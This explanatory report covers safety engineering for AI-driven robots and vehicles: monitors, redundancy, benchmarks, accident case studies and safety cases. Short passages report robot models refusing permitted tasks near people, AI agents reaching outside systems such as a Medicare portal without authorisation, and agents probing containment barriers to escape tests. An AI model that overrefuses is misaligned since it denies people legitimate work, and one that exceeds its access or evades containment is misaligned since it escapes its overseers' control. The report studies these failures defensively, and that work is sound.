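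Limiting the force of a collision works even if no sensor detects the person. A simple model treats the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring with stiffness k. If F is the highest tolerable force, the highest permitted speed is

v = F / √(μ · k), with 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_p

where m_r is the moving mass of the robot and m_p that of the person. With illustrative values of 280 newtons, 25,000 newtons per metre, 10 kilograms for the arm and 40 for the person, the arm may move at 0.63 metres per second. If it carries a 14-kilogram crate, the limit falls to 0.46. The calculation applies only to blunt contact. A box cutter can cause a deep wound with far less force.

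Workspace limits keep the robot out of places where it could do damage. For example, the motion controller might block any command from the model to raise the arm above 1.5 metres or drive the base into the break area. However, TR 5469 warns that overly simple limits can restrict an AI component so much that its behaviour merely follows the limits, which removes the benefit of using AI. It suggests calculating the limits from the machine's current state. The base could then drive at full speed three metres from a rack and at no more than 0.96 metres per second half a metre from it, rather than driving slowly everywhere.

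### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A monitor can also check whether the robot is still within its operational design domain. Some of the conditions are easy to measure. A light sensor can detect that the lamps have failed, a scale can detect an overload, and a map can show that the robot has left the permitted aisles.

Combinations of conditions are harder to check. The training pictures may include kneeling people and dim aisles, but no kneeling people in dim aisles. Each value is within its permitted range, but the network has never been trained on the combination. TR 5469 notes that simple boundaries are unlikely to reveal such gaps when the input has many dimensions. Anomaly detectors check for unusual combinations, but they can rate a picture as normal even when the network gets it wrong.

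Another option is to use the network's uncertainty. The developer can train several networks and treat disagreement as a warning, or have one network give a probability with each answer. The robot then slows down or asks a worker when the uncertainty is too high. This works only if the probabilities match how often the network is right. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence. If the person detector classifies a kneeling worker as a sack with 99 percent confidence, the fallback does not trigger. The fallback is therefore useful as an additional measure, but the scanner must still protect against the most dangerous errors.

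### Redundancy and voting

Instead of a simple monitor, a designer can use several AI components and combine their answers. TR 5469 lists such redundancy as an alternative or addition to a back-up function and a supervision function that keeps the AI within safe limits. The result depends on how the system combines the answers. Suppose three person detectors each miss 1 percent of people and raise a false alarm in 1 percent of empty scenes, and all their errors are independent.

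| Rule for stopping the robot | People missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One detector decides | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three detects a person | 0.0001% | 3% |
| At least two of three detect a person | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The second rule protects people best but triples the false alarms. The third reduces both kinds of error. Both gains depend on the errors being independent, which is difficult to achieve. Three copies of the same fixed network don't provide this independence, because they make the same errors on the same input.

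TR 5469 therefore recommends combining redundancy with diversity. Different teams can build the networks with different training data, labelling rules and formulations of the problem, and run them on different hardware with different sensors. For the robot, different sensors probably help most. A laser scanner doesn't have to recognise a kneeling worker in grey as a person, because it stops the robot when anything is too close.

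### One cause that defeats both

Suppose the planner issues 0.01 dangerous commands per hour and the monitor misses one in 1,000. If the monitor's misses are independent of the planner's errors, 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 dangerous commands per hour get through, or about one every 11 years of continuous running.

Now suppose that 5 percent of the dangerous commands occur when a shared camera blinds both the planner and the monitor. The rate is then

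0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00051 per hour

or one about every 12 weeks. The shared camera alone contributes 0.0005, so the system is about 50 times worse than the first calculation suggested. Making the monitor ten times more reliable in the other 95 percent of cases would hardly change the result. The total would stay within twice the original figure only if fewer than about one dangerous command in 1,000 had a shared cause.

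A better planner may not help either. If a new model makes a tenth as many dangerous mistakes but still makes all those that occur when the camera is blind, the rate of dangerous commands falls from 0.01 to 0.001 per hour, but about 0.0005 per hour still get through. Detecting the blindness would be more effective. If a separate sensor recognised 99 percent of these cases and stopped the robot, the rate of dangerous commands getting through would fall to about 0.000015 per hour.

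Two models can fail together even if they don't share a camera. Suppose two person detectors, like the one in the benchmark example, each miss 5 percent of kneeling people because few people kneel in their training pictures. If 1 percent of people kneel, each detector again misses about one person in 1,000 overall. Multiplying the two overall rates suggests that both detectors miss the same person one time in a million. But for a kneeling person, the chance that both miss is 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400, even if the detectors err independently within that group. Across all people, that makes the rate about 25 in a million. In an aisle where 20 percent of people kneel, it is about 500 in a million.

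Using two different brands of model is therefore weak evidence that they fail independently. The manufacturer would have to compare the two models' actual errors, particularly on cases that are difficult for both. TR 5469 suggests using verification, validation and simulation to show that redundant networks have no common causes of failure. Simulation can support this claim only for the causes the simulator includes.

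### When stopping is dangerous

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, the back-up controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up. The monitor therefore has to predict whether this manoeuvre would still clear the ground, and start it before it is too late.

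A monitor has little time to respond when a humanoid robot's balance controller fails. If the robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres above its feet and the motors no longer balance it, a lean of one degree grows to ten degrees in about 0.9 seconds, by the equations for a rigid stick tipping over. Within that time, the back-up controller has to make the robot take a step or lower it to the floor, perhaps while it is carrying a crate. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's model halts a humanoid's work when a person is near and resumes it once the area is clear. This kind of halt leaves the balance controller running, so it does not protect against a failure in that controller.

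For some machines, the best back-up action depends on the situation. The warehouse robot's gripper should open if it has trapped a hand but stay closed if it is holding a raised drum, so the monitor must detect what is in the gripper. Each additional sensor and rule makes the monitor more complex and harder to verify, until it resembles the component it is supposed to check. A gripper too weak to injure a hand would remove the need to choose, though it might also be too weak to hold the drum.

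Unnecessary stops are also a problem because they give workers a reason to bypass the monitor. If the robot carries out 400 steps an hour and the monitor wrongly stops one in 1,000, there is a false stop every two and a half hours. With 0.01 dangerous commands per hour, that makes 40 false stops for every justified one.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a trade-off between safety and productivity for a simulated robot arm that had learned by trial and error to move a workpiece near a person. In 10,000 test scenarios, each protective measure increased the share of safe runs, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. The measures also interrupted some runs that the arm could have finished safely. The institute considers the loss of productivity acceptable but publishes no rates, so a manufacturer can't tell how much each additional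 stop improved safety.

### Hazards that depend on meaning

A scanner can measure the distance to a worker's hand but can't detect whether the bottle in the robot's gripper contains water or acid. Roboticists call hazards like this semantic because they depend on what things are and what people will do with them. None of the monitors described so far would stop a robot from handing over the wrong chemical if it moved slowly and gently and kept the correct distance.

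Ordinary software can prevent some of these errors. The robot can scan the barcode and hand over the bottle only if the number matches the order. A second check can compare the contents with a list of substances that the worker is allowed to handle. These checks are more dependable than using a model to recognise the liquid, but they can still fail if the label is wrong or a hazard is unlisted.

Developers therefore also want the foundation model to recognise danger. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered approach in which the model reasons about safety before acting, while low-level systems handle tasks such as avoiding collisions. Experiments are needed to determine how much the model can contribute to safety.

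#### The ASIMOV tests

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, which includes questions based on hospital injury reports. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human answers on about 90 percent of these questions. Random answers agreed on 49 percent, which makes the models' result less impressive.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, which tests more than general knowledge. It has 319 written scenarios and 287 generated videos based on injury reports, plus 164 images that come with a physical limit, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". In the image test, the model has to point to the objects the robot can handle, and pointing to even one unsuitable object counts as a violation.

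| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likely injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Judge how an action changes the danger | 74% correct for the best model |
| Judge how severe an injury could be after the action | 66% correct for the best model |
| Find the last moment to prevent an injury in a video | Gemini 2.5 Pro within half a second in 56% of videos |
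| Point only to objects within the robot's limits | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The models were much better at describing danger than at applying a limit to a picture. They were also worse at recognising risks in videos than in text. Smaller, faster models, which robots often need, usually did worse than large ones. Jindal and colleagues reduced the violations by training a robotics model on only 200 additional examples, so part of the weakness is fairly easy to correct. However, they had removed cases on which the human raters disagreed, and a robot in a warehouse would still face such cases.

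In July 2026, Google released ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests models that direct robots. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the model must refuse tasks that exceed operating limits, trigger a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close, avoid passing infeasible tasks to the model that controls the robot's movements, and ask a person for help when an instruction is unclear. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) calls the accompanying Gemini Robotics ER 2 Google's safest robotics model so far.

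Google nevertheless does not offer it as a safety function. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), states that the model should not be used for safety-critical work in which a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that the detection of people is not "a guaranteed safety-rated system". Timing errors support this caution. Hansen and Xu report that the model locates the critical moment in a video with an average error of 0.96 seconds, during which a person walks about a metre and a half. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) adds that benchmarks do not yet measure the full delay between an event and a real robot's reaction.

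#### Tests in which the robot acts

A model may describe a danger correctly and still cause it. In SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test with 750 simulated household tasks, models refused only 5 to 10 percent of the hazardous instructions, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). The same review describes IS-Bench, which checks whether a robot reduces a risk at the right point in a task. Asking models to reason about safety made them safer on this test but less likely to finish the task.

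In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models in a simulator and on a real robot arm. They also built a set of checks, called LEASH, that gives the planner a list of safety rules and sends its decisions to a second, faster model. That model reviews the order, then each action, and finally any opening of the gripper or pouring of a liquid. The table shows how often simulator runs were harmful without and with LEASH, excluding tasks that involved deliberate attacks.

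| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order is harmful, such as putting a phone in water | 11% → 0% | 15% → 0% | 2% → 1% | 83% → 21% |
| The order is acceptable but the obvious way is dangerous | 32% → 0% | 52% → 6% | 22% → 10% | 71% → 14% |
| Something unexpected happens, such as a hand entering the basket | 2% → 0% | 9% → 0% | 18% → 20% | 78% → 18% |
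| The robot has to remember an earlier fact, such as an allergy | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 38% → 0% |

GPT-6 Astra refused most harmful orders, a large improvement on 2024 models, although they were tested on different tasks. It did worse when it had to find a safe way to carry out a normal order. In one run on the real robot arm, it carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Zhu and colleagues count such potential harm together with actual harm, so their percentages are not accident rates.

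On the real arm, each model attempted each task just once with LEASH and once without. Excluding the two attack tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each caused harm in 2 of 11 runs without LEASH, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3, GPT-6.1 Sol in 5 and Grok 4.7 in 10. With LEASH, Grok 4.7 still caused harm in 5 runs and the others in none. But a robot that causes harm in almost a quarter of such tasks would have a 5 percent chance of completing all 11 without harm. Even GPT-6 Astra's 240 harmless simulated runs could only rule out a harm rate above about 1.2 percent, assuming the runs were independent.

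The results also don't show how much protection the second model provides, because Zhu and colleagues did not test its checks separately from the safety rules. The second model blocked about half of the harmful orders in the simulator, and the planners, which had the same rules, refused the rest in the runs with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The planner and the second model also use the same camera pictures and rules, which makes common-cause failures likely. If the rules don't say that solvent must stay away from heaters, both models may overlook the danger.

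Models can also be too cautious near people. On the real arm, the four better models never completed the two tasks of moving a cleaver around a mannequin's hand and handing over a small knife. Most of them refused to move at all. Refusing is safe on a laboratory table, but if a warehouse robot refuses to work near people, its owner will be tempted to loosen the rules.

### People as safety monitors

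Because a person can understand meaning, a worker could supervise the robot. Whether this helps depends first on the time available. If the arm moves at one metre per second and the worker's head is half a metre away, the supervisor has half a second to notice the error, decide and press the button. Even people watching recorded accidents don't agree exactly on the last moment to act. Jindal and colleagues kept only videos for which their five raters' answers had a standard deviation of less than one second, the time this arm takes to travel a metre.

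A supervisor is more useful against slow hazards. If the robot sets an open drum of solvent beside a heater, there may be several minutes to move it. The robot can also wait for approval before it acts, which removes the time pressure, but the supervisor must still pay attention. At 0.01 dangerous commands per hour and 400 steps per hour, the supervisor would review about 40,000 harmless steps for each dangerous one. People in this role tend to trust the machine's suggestion even when they could see that it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Supervisors may also stop requiring approval as they gain experience, as happened among users of Claude Code.

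The supervisor may also miss the same dangers as the planner. If the supervisor watches the robot on a tablet that shows the planner's camera feed, steam hides the danger from both. The supervisor then does little to reduce the 0.0005 dangerous commands per hour that remain when the shared camera is blind. A supervisor standing in the aisle has an independent view but may be in danger too.

TR 5469 warns that human supervision sometimes fails to reduce the risk to a suitable level and can add new risks. In its example, an automated car drives slowly because of black ice. The driver doesn't know about the ice, sees no reason to go so slowly, and takes control.

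The added risk can outweigh the benefit. Suppose a supervisor of the warehouse robot prevents nine out of ten of the 0.0005 dangerous events per hour that the monitor misses, leaving 0.00005. But the supervisor also takes over unnecessarily once every 100 hours, and one in ten of these interventions is dangerous. This adds 0.001 dangerous events per hour, so the total is about twice what it was without the supervisor.

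TR 5469 suggests giving the supervisor a simulation that shows the likely result of each decision. The simulation would help the driver in the example only if it included the ice. The robot's manufacturer could also restrict what the supervisor can do. For example, a worker could be allowed to stop the robot or reject a plan at any time, but not to override the scanner or steer a raised load by hand.

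## What have accidents with AI-driven systems shown?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, and the operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The NTSB is an independent US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame.

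| Time before impact | What the car's software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and expected her either to stand still or to move along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Classified her as a bicycle that would stay out of the car's path |
| 1.5 s | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
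| 1.2 s | Recognised a bicycle in its path, too late to steer around it, and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alarm and began to slow down gently |

The sensors worked throughout. But whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

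Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it feared false alarms. If the car could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Another setting limited how quickly the braking force could build up. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking immediately within these limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to between 30 and 35. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been between 20 and 25.

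### Protections removed one at a time

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off during automated driving because the Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's. In a later test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the collision or slowed down considerably. About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two operators to one, because a new tablet made it easier to record unusual events.

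Each decision had a technical or practical reason, but together they made one person the main protection in an emergency. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

NTSB names the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing cause. The second finding is more useful for designers of future vehicles because the inattention was predictable. According to research cited by NTSB, people are worse at noticing automation failures when those failures are rare. Uber had already caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, although it seldom checked its camera recordings.

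Uber knew enough beforehand to list the event in a standard hazard analysis. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had trained with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Uber later claimed that its improved software would have braked more than four seconds before impact, but this claim relies on hindsight because the engineers simulated a crash whose course they already knew.

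Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 miles per hour. It kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions. It also put two operators in each car, added a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away, and set up a separate safety department.

Much older medical accidents, which involved no AI, followed the removal of a similar independent protection. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. If an operator corrected a typing mistake quickly enough, the software could miss part of the change and fire a beam that was far too strong. An earlier model had the same fault, but its hardware interlocks prevented injuries. The manufacturer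 left these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

The manufacturer included the event "computer selects wrong mode" in its fault tree but dismissed the hazard by giving it a probability of four in a billion, without justification. After the accidents, the manufacturer added independent hardware protection.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco worsened a pedestrian's injuries during a manoeuvre meant to bring the car to a safe state. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from two reports Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering firm Exponent.

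A woman was crossing against the signal and stopped in the lane beside the Cruise car because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver hit her, and the impact threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise software had predicted paths for the woman and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for collisions between other road users. It lost track of her after the first impact. When she entered the Cruise car's lane, immediate braking would still have avoided her, but the car sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

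The Cruise robotaxi ran over the woman and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over and dragged her for 20 feet (six metres). It stopped only because a wheel was slipping, and might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found errors in how the car determined the woman's location, which part of the car had hit her, and the car's own position. Exponent identified no hardware or software fault, so Koopman treats the crash as an example of functional insufficiencies.

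The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term only describes a stable stop and does not guarantee the lowest risk. With a person under the car, the safe choice was to stay still. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Requiring the car to wait for human approval before moving again after a collision could have prevented the dragging.

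The drawback of such a rule is that a stationary car can block traffic or a fire engine. Cruise had already received heavy criticism for cars that stopped in the road, and Koopman considers this a possible motive for the design. The robot's manufacturer would face the same trade-off if it wanted the robot to clear the aisle after hitting something.

Cruise staff called the requirement to track a pedestrian through such a sequence an "insane hypothetical". But a hazard analysis could have identified the danger without predicting that another car would throw someone into the lane. In an STPA table, asking when the command "pull over" falls under "given when unsafe" leads fairly directly to the case of a person under the car, however they got there. This row is easy to write after the accident, and nobody can know whether a particular team would have written it before.

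Even then, the team might have given the event little attention. The ISO 26262 table assigns only ASIL A when injuries are fatal (S3) and the harm can't be avoided (C3) but the situation is very rare (E1). After the crash, Cruise estimated that a similar collision could have recurred every 10 million to 100 million miles (Insurance Journal, 2023). At 25 miles per hour, that is once every 400,000 to 4 million hours, so a small trial fleet might never have revealed the problem.

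California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise stopped its whole driverless fleet two days later. It recalled the software in 950 cars to correct how they behave after a collision. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff.

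### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sometimes stopped correctly for a school bus, then drove past it while its red lights were still flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this to an update released on 20 August, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software had a feature to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After the update, it sometimes treated a waiting car as being in the bus's way and drove the car on to clear the road.

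The feature was older than the update, but this behaviour appeared only when the two were combined. The underlying problem was that the specification did not reliably put waiting for the bus ahead of keeping out of its way. Any hazard analysis could have listed "drives past a loading school bus", since the law forbids it, but foreseeing that a change to the prediction software would cause it is much harder. Repeating the school bus tests after each update would have protected better, provided the tests included buses that stood long enough for the car to change its decision.

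Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025 and reported no collisions. However, on 12 January 2026 another of its cars passed a school bus in Austin, Texas. The immediate cause was different. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the bus.

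This apparent failure of human supervision was also a design problem, because one wrong answer from the assistant could remove the protection. The car could instead have been designed to wait until the bus retracted its stop arms or drove away, with the assistant able to extend the wait but not end it. These conclusions are provisional because the NTSB has not yet determined the cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

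In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's 2025 correction had worked, because most of the incidents the agency knew of happened after the correction. Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

### People and signals that the software forgot

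A Waymo crash in May 2026 resembles the ones in Tempe and San Francisco. The car recognised a police officer's signal to stop at a junction and obeyed it, but passing traffic then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese news report on the recall documents, the software did not fully keep the instruction in force while the officer was out of sight.

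In all three crashes, the software lost or ignored information it had. Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions, Cruise's lost track of a person who had just been hit a few feet away, and Waymo's dropped an instruction that still applied. In STPA terms, the process model changed although the world had not. Three crashes chosen because of their outcome can't show how common this error is, but they suggest a test for the warehouse robot. The tester could have a worker kneel behind a crate and check whether the planner still treats the place as occupied. The robot could be required to treat it as occupied until its cameras have seen it empty, although it would then sometimes wait for people who had already left.

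Waymo also had trouble keeping its cars within their operational design domain. Its cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November 2026. On 6 November, Waymo restricted where the cars could drive, but three more entered a construction zone on 9 November. Waymo then tightened the restrictions, and California barred its cars from freeways. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the United States while it worked on a fix. Nobody was hurt. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls for closed lanes and for hand signals each covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

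### Classifying the causes

The following classification is a judgement based on the published accounts. Most cases have more than one cause.

| Case | Main causes | Could a hazard analysis have listed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Failed human supervision, organisational failure, functional insufficiency | Yes, and Uber trained its operators for it |
| Therac-25 | Software design error, no independent protection | Yes, and the manufacturer dismissed it |
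| Cruise, San Francisco | Wrong safe state, functional insufficiency, organisational failure | Probably the dragging, but hardly the whole sequence |
| Waymo, school buses in 2025 | Specification gap | Yes, but not easily the effect of the update |
| Waymo, Austin in January 2026 | Failed human supervision (provisional) | Yes, as a wrong answer from the remote assistant |
| Waymo, hidden police officer | Functional insufficiency | Probably, since traffic often hides people |
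| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | Functional insufficiency, limits not enforced | Yes, roadworks are common |

The last column makes hazard analysis look more effective than it should, because anyone who knows about the accident can find the right row. In a fair test, analysts who have not heard of the accident would list possible events from the design alone. The test would check whether the accident is on their list and count how many other events are. The count matters because a team that can deal with only 50 events gets little help from a list of 2,000, even if the right one is on it.

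The causes listed in the table also depend on how thoroughly each case was investigated. The NTSB examined Uber's staffing, training and management, so it could find organisational failures. Waymo's recall reports mainly describe software, so the lack of organisational causes in the Waymo rows is not evidence that there were none.

### AI agents in other people's systems

In 2026, AI agents under test or in use reached real outside systems without authorisation. One of these incidents involved an Australian Medicare portal.

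Functional safety is a useful model for containing such agents. A network barrier can do for a software agent what the scanner does for the robot, if it runs on separate equipment and the agent cannot change its settings. Engineers can specify, as they would for a safety function, that the barrier allows connections only to listed addresses and cuts all connections within a stated time if the agent tries any other. Because the list defines the agent's limits, somebody can check them before the test. The barrier can also record every blocked attempt, so the developer learns about near misses before one succeeds.

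The usual safety calculations fit AI agents less well because they treat demands on a protection as events that arise from the equipment's normal operation, whereas an agent may try one route after another to finish its task. Suppose 1,000 routes lead out of a test environment and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being open by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one route is open, and a persistent agent may find it. Security engineers have more suitable methods, since they expect an adversary to look for the weakest point.

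Stopping the agent is also an incomplete safe state, because it prevents further actions but does not retrieve data the agent has already copied. Reading someone's medical record falls outside the IEC definition of harm, although changing a prescription could count as harm because it could injure a patient.

### What incident records leave out

Incident counts are hard to interpret without knowing how often an incident could have occurred. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the school bus fault between 25 September and 14 November 2025. NHTSA put the fleet's distance at about two million miles a week, or roughly 14 million miles over that period, but the citation rate that matters depends on how often the cars met a stopped school bus. If they met one every 10,000 miles, they received a citation in about one encounter out of 117, compared with about one in 12 if they met one every 100,000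 miles. Comparing the cars with human drivers would require the same information about the drivers.

Citations also miss events that nobody saw or reported. Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring, and that case led to no citation. The bus in Austin had cameras that photograph passing cars, but a district without such cameras might have no record of the same behaviour. NHTSA considered it very likely that similar incidents had occurred before the one that prompted its investigation.

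Reports can also leave out the most important fact. Cruise had to report its crash to NHTSA within one day and again within ten days, and neither report mentioned that the car had dragged the woman. According to Koopman, more than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging when the company met regulators. Anyone classifying the crash from these reports would have recorded a collision caused by another driver and missed that the car had entered the wrong safe state.

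Later accounts also have gaps. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel worked for both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the law firm's report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman recommends assuming that both commissioned reports present the most favourable picture possible. The cause field in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, on Cruise's software, contains only "NR".

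Mandatory reporting works better when a crash is easy to recognise. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. Near misses are harder to define, and people often don't notice them. If a pedestrian jumps out of the way, the car's software may record the drive as ordinary.

Near misses can be far more informative than accidents because there are more of them. If workers step out of a robot's way 200 times for every injury, a warehouse that records these events can spot a dangerous aisle long before anyone is hurt. The robot's scanner can log each emergency stop automatically, but not the times when it failed to detect someone who then stepped aside. Those are the most important cases, and the warehouse will learn of them only if workers report them or someone reviews the camera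 recordings. An increase in reports may then only mean that workers have become more willing to report, and a manager who rewards a low number of near misses will probably discourage reporting rather than make the robot safer.

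## Who has to show that the system is safe, and to whom?

A manufacturer has to argue that its robot is safe before the first one goes on sale. Its own managers have to approve the release, an outside assessor may have to examine the design, authorities can ask for the safety documents, and a court may read them if somebody gets hurt. They all need more than test reports, because a report on 3,000 successful trials doesn't show why 3,000 are enough.

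### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is a type of assurance case. In a description published by KAN, the German Commission for Occupational Health and Safety and Standardization, two Fraunhofer researchers recommend assurance cases for technologies that industry has too little experience using in safety-critical applications. Engineers break the main claim down into narrower claims that together support it, until evidence such as a test result directly supports each of the narrowest. Assumptions state the conditions under which a step of the argument holds. Many engineers also record counter-arguments, which are reasons a claim could be false even though the evidence for it is genuine.

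Suppose the manufacturer adds a camera-based person detector that slows the warehouse robot before anyone is close enough for the scanner to stop it. One branch of the safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector overlooks at most one person in 1,000 encounters within five metres |
| Argument | The claim holds if it holds separately for people who are standing, kneeling and partly hidden |
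| Evidence | 3,000 test encounters of each kind without a miss |
| Assumptions | The aisle lights are on, the lens is clean, and the software is the version from the tests |
| Counter-argument | Only 30 different people took part in the kneeling tests |

The counter-argument is serious because the 3,000 encounters may provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones if each of the 30 people always wore the same clothes and knelt in the same way. Thirty encounters without a miss show only that the detector overlooks fewer than about one kneeling person in ten. The manufacturer can repeat the test with more people or limit the claim to people who are standing. If it does neither, an assessor should reject this branch, however good the other evidence is.

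The manufacturer also has to justify the limit of one in 1,000. A proposal from the ExamAI project, described in research for KAN, uses two independent arguments. In the first, the manufacturer aims to show that it chose the most effective practicable combination of measures, taking costs into account. In the second, it gives numerical evidence that the remaining risk is low enough. Both are needed, since a manufacturer using only the first could sell a dangerous robot because nothing better was affordable, and one using only the second could leave out a cheap improvement once it had met the target.

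### The six stages of AMLAS

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a procedure for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component.

| Stage | What the developer does | Example for the person detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Describes the system, its surroundings and the safety requirements that the component has to help meet | Slow the robot when a person is within five metres |
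| 2. Requirements | Turns these into measurable requirements for the component | Overlook at most one person in 1,000 and answer within 0.2 seconds |
| 3. Data | Collects data and justifies that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Pictures of kneeling people from the day and night shifts |
| 4. Learning | Trains the model and records the reasons for its type and settings | A smaller network, because the larger one answered too slowly |
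| 5. Verification | Checks the finished model with data that played no part in training | 3,000 encounters of each kind |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the model and checks that the whole system copes with its remaining errors | A trial in real aisles with the scanner switched on |

In each stage, the developer fills in a prepared argument pattern and attaches the evidence. If problems arise, the developer may have to return to an earlier stage. For example, if verification shows that the detector misses people in hooded jackets, the developer returns to the data.

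As the article for KAN points out, AMLAS does not define what "sufficiently safe" means for an AI system. The limit in stage 2 has to come from the robot's risk assessment, and a developer could carefully complete all six stages even if that limit is far too lenient. AMLAS also suits the detector better than the vision-language planner. It is mainly meant for models that finish learning from labelled examples before use, and a manufacturer that buys a foundation model has seen little of the work that stages 3 and 4 cover.

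### UL 4600 and indicators in operation

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case that covers the whole product, its maintenance and the people around it. It lists many topics and known pitfalls that the manufacturer has to consider, and it requires an independent assessment. Like AMLAS, it does not set a general limit on failures.

The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which continue the safety case once the product is in use. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim may be false, even if nobody has been hurt.

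The robot could save a picture whenever the scanner senses something nearby but the detector has not reported a person. A worker then sorts the pictures by whether they show a person or a crate. With ten encounters an hour, a detector at its limit misses about one person every 100 hours. If the warehouse installs new lamps and the count rises to ten in the same period, the manufacturer can conclude within days that the claim no longer holds, whereas waiting for injuries could take years.

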